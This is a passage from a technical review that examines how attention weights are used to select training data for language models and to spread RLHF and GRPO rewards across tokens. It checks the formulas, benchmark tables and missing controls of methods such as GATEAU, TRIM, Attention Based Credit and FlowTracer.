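To evaluate the selection, the researchers continued pre-training a Llama 3 base model on the chosen windows, mixed with short texts. They then tested it on eight retrieval tasks from the RULER benchmark, which require finding facts hidden in texts of about 32,000 tokens. One baseline chose windows at random. The other, ProLong, scores pairs of segments by the distance between them and by how much one helps a model predict the other. It measures this help using perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, which is high when a model predicts a text poorly. The table shows the average retrieval scores.

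| Tokens of training data | Random | ProLong | LongAttn, 8B scorer | LongAttn, 70B scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 74.0 | 75.1 | 74.9 | 78.8 |
| 3 billion | 76.9 | 80.8 | 80.8 | 80.9 |
| 5 billion | 78.2 | 81.2 | 82.3 | 85.2 |
| 10 billion | 79.6 | 83.4 | 83.2 | 85.3 |
| 20 billion | 81.8 | – | – | – |

Selecting data by attention clearly works better than selecting it at random. With the 8B scorer, 5 billion selected tokens did slightly better than 20 billion random ones. Against ProLong, the 8B scorer was ahead at 5 billion tokens, level at 3 billion and slightly behind at 1 billion and 10 billion, so *LongAttn*'s claim that its models do better at all data sizes holds only for the 70B scorer. The 70B scorer's lead at 5 billion tokens comes largely from one of the eight tasks, on which it scored 84.8, compared with 62.6 for the 8B scorer and 64.8 for ProLong. The table has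 one figure per setting and no measure of variation between runs, so differences of about a point may be due to chance.

On LongBench, a set of 21 tasks with shorter texts, the methods ranked differently. At 5 billion tokens, the 8B scorer averaged 27.5, ProLong 26.9, the 70B scorer 26.8 and random choice 24.5. *LongAttn* suggests that LongBench's texts are too short to show the benefit of the 70B scorer.

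ProLong is close to an ablation method because it measures how much a segment changes the model's predictions. It can take more or less computation than reading attention, depending on the models compared. Scoring the whole pool took LongAttn 50 GPU hours with an 8B model and 100 with a 70B model. ProLong took 600 GPU hours with an 8B model and 30 with a 350-million-parameter model, the kind of small model its designers used.

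The paper's ablations remove only the variance term. Removing it lowered the retrieval score from 80.8 to 78.3 at 3 billion tokens, but only from 82.3 to 82.1 at 5 billion. No run replaced DS with a simpler measure. An obvious candidate is a count of how often rare words recur more than 8,192 tokens apart, since first-layer attention can detect little else. If that count selected equally good data, the attention weights would add nothing. *LADM*, a related 2025 method by Chen, Wu and colleagues, also selects long-context data by using attention scores to measure long-range dependencies.

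### When attention and the answer disagree

*GATEAU* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) selects examples for supervised fine-tuning, each with a long input, an instruction *x* and a response *y*. It chooses examples that are hard because of long-range dependencies, on the theory that a model learns most about long inputs from these.

GATEAU has two components, and only one uses attention. The other compares the perplexity of the response under two versions of the same model, one built for short contexts and one for long contexts. If the perplexity is much higher under the short-context version, the example probably requires distant information.

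The attention component divides the input into segments $s_1, \dots, s_N$ of 128 tokens. For each segment, it calculates the perplexity of the response given only that segment and the instruction. This is a form of the sufficiency test, and a low perplexity suggests that the segment supports the response. The component also measures how much attention the response tokens give to each segment, averaged over all layers, heads and response positions. It applies a softmax to each list of numbers and takes the cosine of the results:

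$$P_i = \text{softmax}_i\big(\text{PPL}(y \mid s_i, x)\big), \qquad A_i = \text{softmax}_i(\bar{\alpha}_i), \qquad \text{CAS} = \frac{\sum_i P_i A_i}{\|P\| \, \|A\|}$$

Here $\bar{\alpha}_i$ is the average attention per token in segment *i*. Since $P_i$ is large for segments that don't help, a high CAS is supposed to mean that the model attends to the wrong segments. Si and colleagues take this as a sign that the model struggles to understand the input, and rank the example higher.

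The same score can arise in other ways. Suppose a contract has 100 segments and the response states its termination date, which appears in segment 40. The model predicts the response easily from segment 40 alone, but when it is given the full contract, most of its attention, averaged over its heads, goes to segments 1 and 99. The model may have trouble finding the date. But a few retrieval heads may also find it easily while hundreds of other heads attend to the opening and the most recent text, in which case the average makes an easy example look hard.

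The perplexities may also be wrong even when the model attends to the right segments. To answer which of two contracts ends first, for example, the model needs a date from each of two segments. Because neither segment is enough alone, they may both get a high perplexity, and GATEAU would count attention to them as a mistake. It would then select an example with a real long-range dependency, even though the model had attended to the right text.

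One more run per example could help distinguish a hard example from a misleading average. If deleting segment 40 from the full contract made the response much less likely, that would mean the model was using the segment despite giving it little attention. Results from other attribution methods suggest that misleading scores are a serious possibility. *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* tested seven methods on long texts with one relevant passage and found that they consistently gave some importance to irrelevant text, and more as inputs got longer. If averaged attention has the same fault, CAS could reflect length rather than difficulty.

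Another problem is that the formula barely distinguishes between segments with high and low attention. The attention from a response token sums to one, so the average per token in a segment of 128 tokens is at most 1/128, or about 0.008. The softmax exponentiates these averages, and $e^{0.008}$ is about 1.008. The most attended segment can therefore have an $A_i$ at most about 0.8% higher than that of a segment with no attention.

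Suppose three segments have $P$ values of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. CAS is 0.850 if all the attention goes to the first, most helpful segment, and 0.853 if it all goes to the third, least helpful one. With plain shares of attention instead of the softmax, the two results would be 0.15 and 0.88. Unless the software rescales attention in a way the formula doesn't show, CAS mostly measures how evenly the segments support the response and hardly depends on where the attention goes.

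Training on the examples GATEAU selected worked better than training on the full dataset. Si and colleagues applied GATEAU to LongAlign, a set of 10,000 long examples with responses by the language model Claude 2.1, and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the top-ranked examples plus short conversations. On LongBench-Chat, where GPT-4 grades answers to 50 questions about long texts, a model trained on no long examples scored 37.4% and a model trained on all of them scored 48.8%. Models trained on GATEAU's top 10%, 30% and 50% scored 55.4%, 57.8% and 56.8%. The main experiments didn't include a random subset of the same size, but three other selection methods scored only 49.6% to 50.6% with half the data, so the smaller dataset alone probably doesn't explain the gain.

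The next table shows the LongBench-Chat results when the researchers removed each component. All rows except the last use half the long examples. "Limited" means training included only 10% of the short conversations.

| Selection | 7B | 7B, limited | 13B | 13B, limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both components | 56.8 | 59.0 | 61.4 | 62.6 |
| Without the attention component | 53.2 | 53.2 | 60.2 | 59.6 |
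| Without the two-model component | 52.8 | 54.4 | 60.6 | 60.4 |
| No selection, all long examples | 48.8 | 50.8 | 59.4 | 54.2 |

Removing the attention component lowered the score by 1.2 to 5.8 points. The test had only 50 questions, each graded out of ten, so 1.2 points is six marks in total, and the larger differences are more convincing. But removing the component also removed the segment perplexities. Shuffling the attention weights among the segments instead would isolate their effect. If the formula is accurate, the shuffled run would select almost the same examples, which would mean the improvement came from the perplexities.

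Si and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to rate the 100 examples with the highest combined scores and the 100 with the lowest. The top examples had more coherent inputs, depended more on having a long input, and had more helpful and faithful responses. Their instructions were only slightly more complex, which the researchers attribute to the dataset's instructions being uniformly simple. GATEAU may therefore have selected for quality more than for difficulty.

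### Matching tokens to a target task

*TRIM* (Nagaraj, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) selects examples that resemble a target task, whereas the selectors above look for dependencies inside an example. It starts with a pool of about 270,000 instruction examples from four sources and a few examples of the task, such as ten problems from GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark. It briefly fine-tunes a scoring model on a random 5% of the pool, then uses that model to find the examples most like the target.

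TRIM first gives each token in the target examples a saliency, which combines the attention it gives with the attention it receives:

$$Q_i = 1 - \frac{H_i}{\log n_i}, \qquad K_i = \frac{1}{m_i} \sum_{r \ge i} \alpha_{ri}, \qquad a_i = \tfrac{1}{2} Q_i + \tfrac{1}{2} K_i$$

$H_i$ is the entropy of the attention weights from position *i*, and $n_i$ is the number of tokens that position can attend to. The entropy is low when the weights concentrate on a few tokens. $K_i$ is the average weight token *i* receives from the $m_i$ positions that can attend to it. TRIM averages $Q$ and $K$ over all heads in the last six layers, and rescales $K$ to run from 0 to 1 within each text before adding the two.

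The attention sink can distort both halves. An idle head with nearly all its weight on the sink has very low entropy, so $Q$ counts the position as sharply focused. The sink gets a $K$ of 1 after the rescaling, which squeezes the values of all other tokens towards 0. Dividing by $m_i$ also does not fully correct for position. If attention is even throughout a 500-token text, the first token still receives an average weight of 0.0136 and the last only 0.002.

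TRIM then builds a "fingerprint" for each vocabulary item *t* in the target examples. It takes the model's last-layer vector for every occurrence *o* of the item, scales it to length one, and combines the results $\hat{h}_o$ using the saliencies as weights:

$$f_t = \frac{\sum_{o \in O_t} a_o \hat{h}_o}{\big\| \sum_{o \in O_t} a_o \hat{h}_o \big\|}$$

$O_t$ is the set of all occurrences of *t*. To score a candidate from the pool, TRIM takes the cosine between each token's last-layer vector and the fingerprint of the same vocabulary item. If an item has no fingerprint, TRIM uses the fingerprint of the item with the nearest embedding and multiplies the cosine by a penalty (0.9 in the main setup for the MMLU benchmark). The candidate's score is half the mean of these cosines plus half the highest, with a small bonus for the share of its tokens that TRIM scored.

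Attention-based saliency therefore matters only when TRIM combines several occurrences of the same item. If "half" appears once in the ten target problems, its saliency cancels out of the formula, and the fingerprint is the vector at that position. If it appears twice, saliency affects the fingerprint only to the extent that the two vectors differ. Suppose their cosine is 0.8 and the saliencies are 0.6 and 0.4. The resulting fingerprint has a cosine of 0.998 with the equally weighted one. With saliencies of 0.9 and 0.1, the cosine is still 0.97. Most of the information in a fingerprint comes from the vectors, which also depend on the model's attention, but using them doesn't require treating attention weights as a measure of importance.

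Nagaraj and colleagues compared TRIM with LESS (Xia and colleagues, 2024), which uses gradients to calculate how training on a candidate would change the model's parameters. LESS gives priority to candidates that would change them in the same direction as the target examples. These gradients differ from the ones used in attribution methods, which are gradients of the output with respect to input tokens. The table compares TRIM and LESS at a budget of 5% of the pool, with Llama-2-7B as the model.

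| Measure | TRIM | LESS |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on general benchmarks | 48.56% | 48.27% |
| Accuracy on GSM8K | 29.52% | 20.72% |
| Hours to select the data | 4.40 | 35.76 |
| Average length of examples selected for GSM8K | 446 tokens | 323 tokens |

On the general benchmarks, the difference of 0.29 points is about the size of the variation between repeated runs. TRIM is about eight times faster than LESS, which is less than the "orders of magnitude" stated in the paper. LESS needs a backward pass for every candidate at each of several checkpoints (saved stages of training), while TRIM needs one forward pass per candidate.

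TRIM's most striking result is on GSM8K, where it got nearly the full benefit of training on the whole pool from a twentieth of the examples. Random selection scored 18.21% and the whole pool 30.25%. But at the average lengths in the table, the 5% budget of about 13,500 examples comes to 6.0 million tokens for TRIM and 4.4 million for LESS. Practitioners rarely control for the number of training tokens when they compare data filters, according to an unrelated paper on token-budgeted data mining whose method is also called *TRIM*.

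Nagaraj and colleagues present the greater length as a sign that their method avoids a bias towards short examples. But TRIM's score includes the highest cosine in the example, and the highest of 446 values will tend to exceed the highest of 323, which could create a bias towards long examples. TRIM's selections for GSM8K also drew heavily on a source with worked, step-by-step answers, which tend to be long and are what a model needs to train on for mathematics. LESS still favoured a general instruction set. Random examples from the step-by-step source would be a useful baseline, since a pipeline could select them without a scoring model. Nagaraj and colleagues argue against explaining performance by source alone, because taking more from a given source did not reliably improve it across tasks and methods.

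Their appendices vary many parts of the method, including the number of layers and the use of $Q$ or $K$ alone, but not whether attention weights help at all. No run uses uniform or shuffled saliencies. Several of their other results suggest that such a run would make little difference:

- On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, reading attention from the last 3, 6 or 12 layers gave accuracies between 48.8% and 49.4%.
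- One variant multiplied each saliency by a measure of the item's rarity in the pool. Every occurrence of an item has the same rarity, so the factor cancels out of the fingerprint formula, as it does for an item that occurs once. Accuracy on MMLU was 49.31% with the factor and 49.43% without it, which is within the noise.
- Scoring with the original model instead of the briefly fine-tuned one lowered MMLU accuracy to 44.3%, slightly below the 45.6% of Llama-2-7B with no fine-tuning at all. The quality of the last-layer vectors seems to matter far more than the choice of attention layers, although the brief fine-tuning changes the attention too.
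- When the researchers gave all ten GSM8K target problems the wrong answers, accuracy fell only from 29.5% to 27.3%, still well above LESS.

As Nagaraj and colleagues say, mismatched answers should disrupt the attention between a problem and its solution. They attribute the small loss to similar tokens that remain in the target examples. This explanation fits a method that mainly matches vocabulary in context. In an earlier set of experiments with a 1-billion-parameter model, average accuracy was 42.0% with random selection, 44.0% with word matching using the search formula BM25, 44.2% with LESS, and 45.4% with TRIM.

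TRIM's advantage over LESS also disappears when the pool consists of mathematics. With half of a 262,000-example pool, TRIM averaged 48.1% on three benchmarks that share sources with the data and 52.0% on three that don't. LESS averaged 48.2% and 52.0%, and random selection averaged 40.5% and 49.1%.

The scoring model's attention doesn't need to match that of the model being trained. An 8-billion-parameter Llama averaged 64.2% on three common-sense benchmarks after training on examples chosen using a 1-billion-parameter Llama, compared with 63.5% for examples chosen using the 8-billion-parameter model itself and 62.6% for random examples. The results were similar for a Mistral model. TRIM's score therefore seems to depend more on the text than on the workings of any one model. This is convenient for selecting data, but it gives no reason to think that the attention weights are faithful.

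### Disabling heads instead of reading weights

Some selectors use attention to decide what to ablate, and then score each example by the result. *AIR* (2025) starts by identifying the retrieval heads that matter most for reasoning in an existing model. It disables their influence to create a weakened copy of the model, and compares how well the two predict each training example. In its simplest form, with $H$ for the disabled heads, the score is a difference between two losses:

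$$I(x) = L_{\setminus H}(x) - L(x)$$

If disabling the heads raises the loss on a worked proof from 2.0 to 2.6 but the loss on a list of addresses only from 2.0 to 2.1, the proof scores 0.6 and the list 0.1. AIR calculates such scores for whole examples and for single reasoning steps, so a pipeline can give some steps more weight in fine-tuning. It reports consistently better reasoning from this method than from selection by simpler criteria such as length, entropy or overall loss. AttentionInfluence (2025) also disables heads and measures the change in loss. Delta-AttnMask does something similar by masking the regions of the input that get attention.

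These methods don't need to assume that a high attention weight shows what the model uses. If someone picks heads that do nothing for a text, disabling them barely changes the loss, so the text gets a score near zero. A method that reads weights directly has no such safeguard. Scoring takes little compute, since each example needs two forward passes and no backward pass.

As in other ablations, part of the rise in loss may only reflect general damage to the model. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads would show how much. A high score also doesn't guarantee that an example is worth learning from. Retrieval heads copy information from earlier in a text, so a document that repeats the same legal notice on every page could become much harder to predict without them. A selector would then rank it alongside the proofs.

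## Dividing a reward among tokens by attention

Dividing a reward among the tokens of a response leaves less room for error than selecting documents. Each wrong weight changes what the model learns about a particular token, while a document selector can score a few tokens wrongly and still choose a good document.

### One reward for many choices

In RLHF, the reward model scores only the finished response. Chan and colleagues use proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that treats each token as a separate choice and usually receives the whole score at the last token. Identifying which earlier choices raised the score therefore takes many responses. Suppose choosing one word over another raises the score by 0.1 on average, while the rest of the response makes the score vary with a standard deviation of 1. Detecting that difference at two standard errors takes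 about 800 responses with each word.

PPO reduces this noise with a value network, which predicts the remaining reward at each position. A token's advantage is roughly how much better the outcome was than the network predicted, and PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely. But the value network learns from the same late scores, so its predictions are poor early in training.

Longer responses make the problem worse. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment methods, gives typical lengths of about 500 tokens for school mathematics and 10,000 to 30,000 or more for hard competition problems. Agents that use tools over many turns routinely produce 100,000 to 500,000 tokens before receiving any signal of success or failure.

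Zhang also defines what credit for a single choice would be. Restore the exact situation just before token $y^t$, let the model continue once from that token and once from an alternative $a'$, and compare the average rewards $R$:

$$\Delta_t = \mathbb{E}\big[R \mid y^{<t}, y^t\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[R \mid y^{<t}, a'\big]$$

Measuring this directly requires generating many continuations for every token, so most methods use a substitute. Zhang warns against treating a substitute as causal credit unless someone has calibrated it against such comparisons. Attention is an especially indirect substitute because it reflects how the reward model processes a finished text, while $\Delta_t$ reflects what would have happened if the language model had written something else. The first word of an answer can determine the rest of the answer even if the reward model gives that word little attention.

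### Attention Based Credit

Chan and colleagues call their method Attention Based Credit. Let $r$ be the reward model's score for the whole response, and let $\alpha_t$ be the attention weight of the reward model's final position on token *t*, averaged over the heads of the last layer. The method rescales these weights to sum to one over the response, leaving out the prompt. Token *t* then receives

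$$\hat{r}_t = \beta \, \alpha_t \, r + (1 - \beta) \, R_t$$

where $R_t$ is the ordinary reward, equal to $r$ at the last token and zero elsewhere. The setting $\beta$, between 0 and 1, controls how much of the score the method spreads out.

Suppose a response consists of the last three tokens of a film review, "deeply", "moving" and a full stop, and the reward model scores it 4.0. At the final position, the reward model's attention weights on the three tokens are 0.05, 0.15 and 0.30, and the rest of the weight is on the prompt. Rescaled to sum to 1, the three weights become 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60. With $\beta$ at 1, the tokens receive 0.4, 1.2 and 2.4. With $\beta$ at 0.5, they receive 0.2, 0.6 and 3.2.

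All the token rewards have the same sign as the score. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that if a response has both good and bad parts and the reward model attends to both, the method rewards both or penalizes both. They add that such a response tends to score near zero, which limits the effect of this error.

The sign of a token's reward can also be arbitrary. A reward model trained on preference pairs learns only the differences between scores, so a model that subtracts 5 from every score fits the data equally well. The review above would then score −1.0, and "moving" would get a penalty of 0.3 instead of a reward of 1.2. The value network can learn to predict part of this shift, but the size of each token's reward still depends on a zero point that the preference data don't determine.

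### What the guarantee covers

To prove that a model optimal for the divided reward is also optimal for the original one, Chan and colleagues rely on a 1999 theorem by Ng, Harada and Russell about potential functions, which give each state a number. Adding the change in such a function to the reward at every step leaves the best policies (rules for choosing actions) as they were. In text generation, the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far. The potential that Chan and colleagues use is

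$$\Phi(s_t) = r \sum_{i \le t} \alpha_i$$

But $r$ and the weights exist only once the response is finished. After "deeply", the potential is 0.4 if the review continues with "moving" and scores 4.0, but −0.4 if it continues with "boring" and scores −4.0 with the same weights. The theorem requires $\Phi$ to be a function of the state, and here the same state has two potentials. If the model always picks its most probable token, each state has only one continuation, but that continuation changes as training changes the model.

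The conclusion survives because a simpler argument supports it. Since the weights sum to one, the rewards for any complete response add up to

$$\sum_t \hat{r}_t = \beta \, r \sum_t \alpha_t + (1 - \beta) \, r = r$$

Each response keeps the same total reward, so each policy keeps the same expected total, and the best policy stays the best. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use this argument in *SCAR* to prove the same guarantee for a method that divides the reward by Shapley values. The argument also covers $\beta = 1$, which Chan and colleagues exclude from their proof although it gave their best results on film reviews.

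The guarantee also covers an even split, random weights, and a rule that gives the whole score to the first token, so it is not evidence that attention is faithful. It doesn't mean that training will find the best policy either, because PPO evaluates each token by the sum of the rewards from that token onwards. The table shows those sums for the three-token review.

| Division of the score | Reward at each token | Reward from each token onwards |
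|---|---|---|
| Single final reward | 0, 0, 4.0 | 4.0, 4.0, 4.0 |
| Even split | 1.33, 1.33, 1.33 | 4.0, 2.67, 1.33 |
| Attention | 0.4, 1.2, 2.4 | 4.0, 3.6, 2.4 |
| All on the first token | 4.0, 0, 0 | 4.0, 0, 0 |

In the last row, no reward arrives after the first token, so PPO gets no signal about whether "moving" was a better choice than "boring". An algorithm can normally ignore rewards that came before a choice, because the choice couldn't have affected them. Here it could have, because the first token's reward depends on the words that follow. Placing credit too early therefore hides the effect of later words, whereas placing it too late is close to giving a single reward at the end.

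Discounting, which makes later rewards count for less, breaks the guarantee. With a discount of 0.9 per token, the attention weights in the table give the review a total reward of 3.42. Another review with the same score but weights of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 would total 3.80, so the model could increase its reward by writing text whose early tokens draw more attention. Chan and colleagues and Cao and colleagues avoid this by not discounting. But PPO's usual estimate of the advantage also gives less weight to later prediction errors, so the timing of rewards still matters whenever the value network's predictions are wrong.

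Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, avoid the dependence on later words. They credit each token with the change in the reward model's score when that token joins the text so far:

$$\tilde{r}_t = r(x, y^{\le t}) - r(x, y^{<t})$$

The potential here is the score of the unfinished text, which depends only on the tokens up to that point. The rewards add up to the full score minus the score of the prompt alone, and the model can't change the prompt. But the method requires the reward model to score unfinished text, although it was trained only on complete responses.

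### Results against an even split

Chan and colleagues tested attention credit on three tasks. A GPT-2 model wrote film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the reward model. A 6-billion-parameter model summarised Reddit posts, and a 7-billion-parameter model answered requests in a single turn. The researchers kept the total reward and the PPO settings the same for every method. The table gives 95% confidence intervals and the reward averaged over training, which reflects both how fast the model learned and the level it reached.

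| Task | Attention | Single final reward | Even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8.32 ± 0.16 | 7.21 ± 0.39 | 6.60 ± 0.19 |
| Summaries | 9.18 ± 0.17 | 9.03 ± 0.13 | 9.03 ± 0.15 |
| Dialogue | 6.55 ± 0.04 | 5.78 ± 0.14 | 6.44 ± 0.06 |

Dividing the reward by attention clearly helped on film reviews, where it beat an even split by 1.72 and reached the single-reward method's best level in fewer than half the steps. On summaries, the differences among the three methods were within the margin of error. In dialogue, dividing the reward by attention gained 0.77 over giving a single final reward, but an even split gained 0.66 without any measure of importance, so about 86% of the improvement came from spreading the reward across tokens.

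Chan and colleagues ran another experiment on film reviews that comes close to a shuffled control. They took the attention weights from the language model that wrote the review instead of from the reward model. This did slightly better than the even split and about as well as a single final reward, but much worse than the original method. The source of the weights therefore mattered on this task. The language model's weights may also have been more or less concentrated than the reward model's, a difference that shuffling the reward model's weights would have removed.

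When Chan and colleagues forced the reviews to be longer, up to 140–160 tokens, training with a single reward became unstable and often lost a good policy after finding it. All the methods that spread the reward, including the even split, stayed stable. An automated judge preferred the attention-trained dialogue model to the single-reward model 69% of the time. But they report no such comparison with the even split, so the preference may have little to do with attention.

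Outside tests have been less favourable. Li, Li and colleagues found that attention credit did worse than ordinary PPO on question answering. They suggest that the weights don't capture what each token contributed to the score and so misguide the model. They had an interest in the outcome because they were also testing their own method, which came first, but the result is still independent evidence against the claim that attention credit has no downside.

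### Shapley values instead of attention

Cao and colleagues object to using attention weights to assign credit for three reasons: researchers dispute whether the weights explain a model's output, the last layer's weights don't capture much of the processing that leads to the score, and the weights can't be negative. Their method uses the reward model to score partial versions of the response, with blanks in place of missing pieces. It then assigns each piece's Shapley value as a reward at the piece's last token.

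One of the paper's examples is a film review that calls some scenes "disturbing to sit through" before praising a "powerful and moving story". Attention credit put much of the reward on the final full stop and almost none on the important earlier words. The Shapley method gave "moving" 4.0 and "powerful" 2.2, and it gave every word of "disturbing to sit through" a negative reward. Credit placed the way attention placed it would train the model much as a single final reward does. This can't be typical of film reviews, or attention credit could hardly have beaten the single reward by 1.11 in the earlier experiments.

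The next table shows the average reward on held-out prompts after training, over five runs. The Shapley method scored highest on all three tasks, ahead of attention credit and the two baselines.

| Task | Single final reward | Even split | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Summaries | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Dialogue | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

In Cao and colleagues' experiments, the even split beat the single reward on film reviews but lost to it in dialogue. Chan and colleagues had found the reverse on both tasks. Cao and colleagues used the same code here, but with different batch sizes and response lengths, and they measured the trained model instead of averaging over training. The benefit of an even split evidently depends on such details, so the 86% figure for dialogue may not hold in other set-ups. For summaries, Cao and colleagues had trouble reproducing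 the earlier results and switched to different code.

Automated judges compared about 1,000 outputs from each pair of methods. They preferred the Shapley method to attention credit for 60.3% of summaries and 54.9% of dialogue responses. They preferred it to ordinary RLHF, which uses a single final reward, at nearly the same rates, 61.2% and 56.3%. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.6 points. By this indirect measure, attention credit produced text no better than ordinary RLHF did, which is hard to reconcile with the 69% preference in the earlier study.

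Shapley values take much more computation than attention weights. With every token as a separate piece, 1,000 training steps on summaries took 48 GPU hours for a 1-billion-parameter model. Grouping tokens into phrases with a grammatical parser cut this to 7 hours, with similar results. For the same GPU time, attention credit earned more reward than the token version but less than the phrase version.

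Shapley values measure how the reward model's score changes when parts of a finished text are blanked out, which still isn't the effect of choosing a different word. Cao and colleagues write that ideally they would keep the chosen pieces and have the language model regenerate the rest. That would come closer to Zhang's definition, but they use blanks because that is practical. The method also doesn't work when the reward comes from a program that checks only the final answer, as is common in mathematics.

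### Rescaling updates in reasoning training

When a program can check answers, training needs no reward model. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for such problems, samples several responses to the same question and compares each response's reward $R_i$ with the group's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma_R$:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma_R}$$

Every token of response *i* gets the same advantage $A_i$. With no reward model's attention to read, several recent methods use signals from the model in training and multiply each token's advantage by its own factor:

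$$\tilde{A}_{i,t} = \gamma_{i,t} \, A_i$$

*Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning* (2025) derives these factors from attention patterns. It gives extra credit to anchors, which are tokens that strongly influence later ones, and to "preplan" tokens, which prepare for what follows. If an anchor mostly depends on the preplan token before it, the method passes part of the anchor's credit back to that token.

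The argument from equal totals doesn't apply here, because these methods change the updates and not the reward. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) argues that the direction of an update needs a reliable source, while a denser signal can set its size. In its method, the reward determines whether a token becomes more or less likely, and a teacher signal determines only by how much. Scaling each token's update by a positive factor in GRPO also preserves that token's direction, but it can change the direction of the average update.

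Suppose a model can open a proof with "Let" or "Consider", and either word leads to a correct answer half the time. Correct responses have an advantage of 1 and wrong ones −1, so the updates cancel on average and neither word becomes more likely. Now suppose the method gives "Let" a factor of 1.5 in correct responses and 1 in wrong ones. Its average update becomes 0.5 × 1.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.25, and the model learns to prefer "Let" even though it works no better than "Consider". This can happen whenever the factors depend on whether the response was correct, as they may when a method traces importance back from the answer. AttentionPO, the preference method of Huang and colleagues, also applies its weights to a loss rather than a reward.

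### Tracing attention to the answer

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Reasoning Flow?*, call the direct use of raw attention insufficient for assigning credit. Much of the attention in a chain of reasoning goes to ideas that the model later drops, so early premises get too little credit and tokens close to the answer get too much. Their method, FlowTracer, keeps only the attention that leads to the answer. Let $W_{ik}$ be the attention that a later token *k* gives to token *i*, averaged over heads and the middle third of the layers. FlowTracer works backwards from the answer to compute how much of each token's influence reaches it, then reweights the links:

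$$h(i) = \sum_{k > i} W_{ik} \, h(k), \qquad W'_{ik} = \frac{W_{ik} \, h(k)}{h(i)}$$

For example, a premise might get a weight of 0.4 from a calculation and 0.6 from an aside. The calculation has an $h$ of 0.5, and the aside has an $h$ of 0 because it never reaches the answer. The premise's $h$ is therefore 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.2, and all its reweighted flow goes through the calculation. FlowTracer sends one unit of flow from the question to the answer along these links, then makes updates 1.5 times as large for the 40% of tokens with the most flow. The method adds 2% to 5% to the training time.

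Dong and colleagues also checked their scores by ablation, which few attention pipelines do. On school mathematics problems, they blocked attention to 20% of the tokens and had the model answer again. The answer changed in 45.9% of cases when they blocked high-flow tokens, 29.5% when they blocked random tokens and 14.9% when they blocked low-flow tokens. This is good evidence that high-flow tokens carry information the model uses, although they did not test blocking tokens chosen by raw attention.

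The training experiments compare several ways of choosing which tokens get extra credit and keep everything else the same. The attention method ranks tokens by their highest attention scores. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks for two Qwen3 models, with responses limited to about 1,000 or 8,000 tokens.

| Tokens with extra credit | 4B, 1K | 4B, 8K | 8B, 1K | 8B, 8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
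| None (plain GRPO) | 37.1 | 44.8 | 39.4 | 50.3 |
| Random | 37.2 | 44.7 | 39.6 | 50.9 |
| Largest gradients | 36.7 | 46.3 | 40.0 | 49.5 |
| Highest attention | 38.6 | 47.2 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
| FlowTracer | 39.4 | 48.6 | 43.4 | 52.5 |

Attention beat random choice by 1.4 to 2.5 points in three settings and tied with it in the fourth. This is the most direct evidence that where attention falls can help training, because the random arm also gives extra credit but uses no importance signal. Attention also beat the gradient baseline in every column, so a measure that does better in tests of faithfulness isn't necessarily a better training signal.

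The results need some caution because the table has no measure of variation between runs, and some rows in the paper look like copying errors. On Llama-3.1-8B, the random arm and an arm based on the model's uncertainty have identical scores on all five benchmarks. On the 4B Qwen model, another baseline has the same 1K scores as the random arm and the same 8K scores as the uncertainty arm.

FlowTracer's lead over raw attention also depends on the share of tokens that get extra credit. With the 8B model at 1K, it averaged 43.4 with a 40% share, but only 40.1 at 20% and 40.2 at 60%, both below the attention baseline's 41.3. Dong and colleagues chose the share empirically and show its effect on the same benchmarks, so some of the lead may come from tuning.

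Using the size of the flow did much worse than using its rank. When Dong and colleagues multiplied each update by the raw flow, the 4B model's average at 1K fell to 28.7, far below plain GRPO, because a few tokens had extremely high scores. Attention weights are often as uneven, and Attention Based Credit uses their size directly.

Many high-flow tokens are punctuation marks, line breaks and mathematical symbols. Giving extra credit only to high-flow delimiters raised the average from plain GRPO's 37.1 to 38.8, most of the way to the full method's 39.4. Giving it only to high-flow content words raised the average to 37.6. The update at a comma changes how likely the model is to write that comma, and only indirectly changes the information the comma makes available to later tokens, which may well be why it matters. A test that gave every delimiter extra credit, regardless of attention, would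 show how much the flow calculation adds.

### Gradients as the weights

Pala, Toh and Poria (2026), in *GRAIL*, reject attention as an unreliable guide to causal effect and use gradients to set the factors. They measure how sensitive the loss on the final answer, $L_{\text{ans}}$, is to the embedding $e_t$ of each earlier token:

$$s_t = \left\| \frac{\partial L_{\text{ans}}}{\partial e_t} \odot e_t \right\|$$

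The symbol $\odot$ stands for multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate. Because a few tokens have scores thousands of times larger than the rest, GRAIL takes logarithms, rescales them to an average of 1, and limits the resulting factors to between 0.5 and 5. GRAIL needs one extra forward and one extra backward pass per response.

Across five models and six mathematics benchmarks, GRAIL raised average accuracy by 3.60 points over a version of GRPO. But the main results for the two Qwen3 models come from applying the factors only to wrong responses. Applying them to all responses reduced the gain from 3.66 to 2.95 points on the 4B model and from 4.32 to 1.07 on the 8B model. Applying them only to correct responses left the 4B model at 53.3%, below plain GRPO's 55.2%. Some of the most striking gains were also measured on few questions. On a 2024 competition with 30 problems and three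 attempts at each, the 4B model's rise from 27.8% to 36.7% amounts to eight more correct answers out of 90.

GRAIL beat another gradient-based method by 1.5 and 6.3 points, but Pala and colleagues did not compare it with attention or with random factors. GRAIL's weights also peak in the first and last tenths of the reasoning, whatever those parts contain. Shuffled factors and factors that depend only on position would be useful controls.

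In an ablation, Pala and colleagues measured sensitivity at the second-to-last layer instead of the input embeddings, and the 4B model's accuracy fell from 58.2% to 53.4%, below plain GRPO. By that depth, attention has already moved most of the information between positions, and the gradient can no longer trace it back to the earlier tokens. This result is also relevant to Attention Based Credit, which takes its weights from the last layer alone.

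### Focused and diffuse attention

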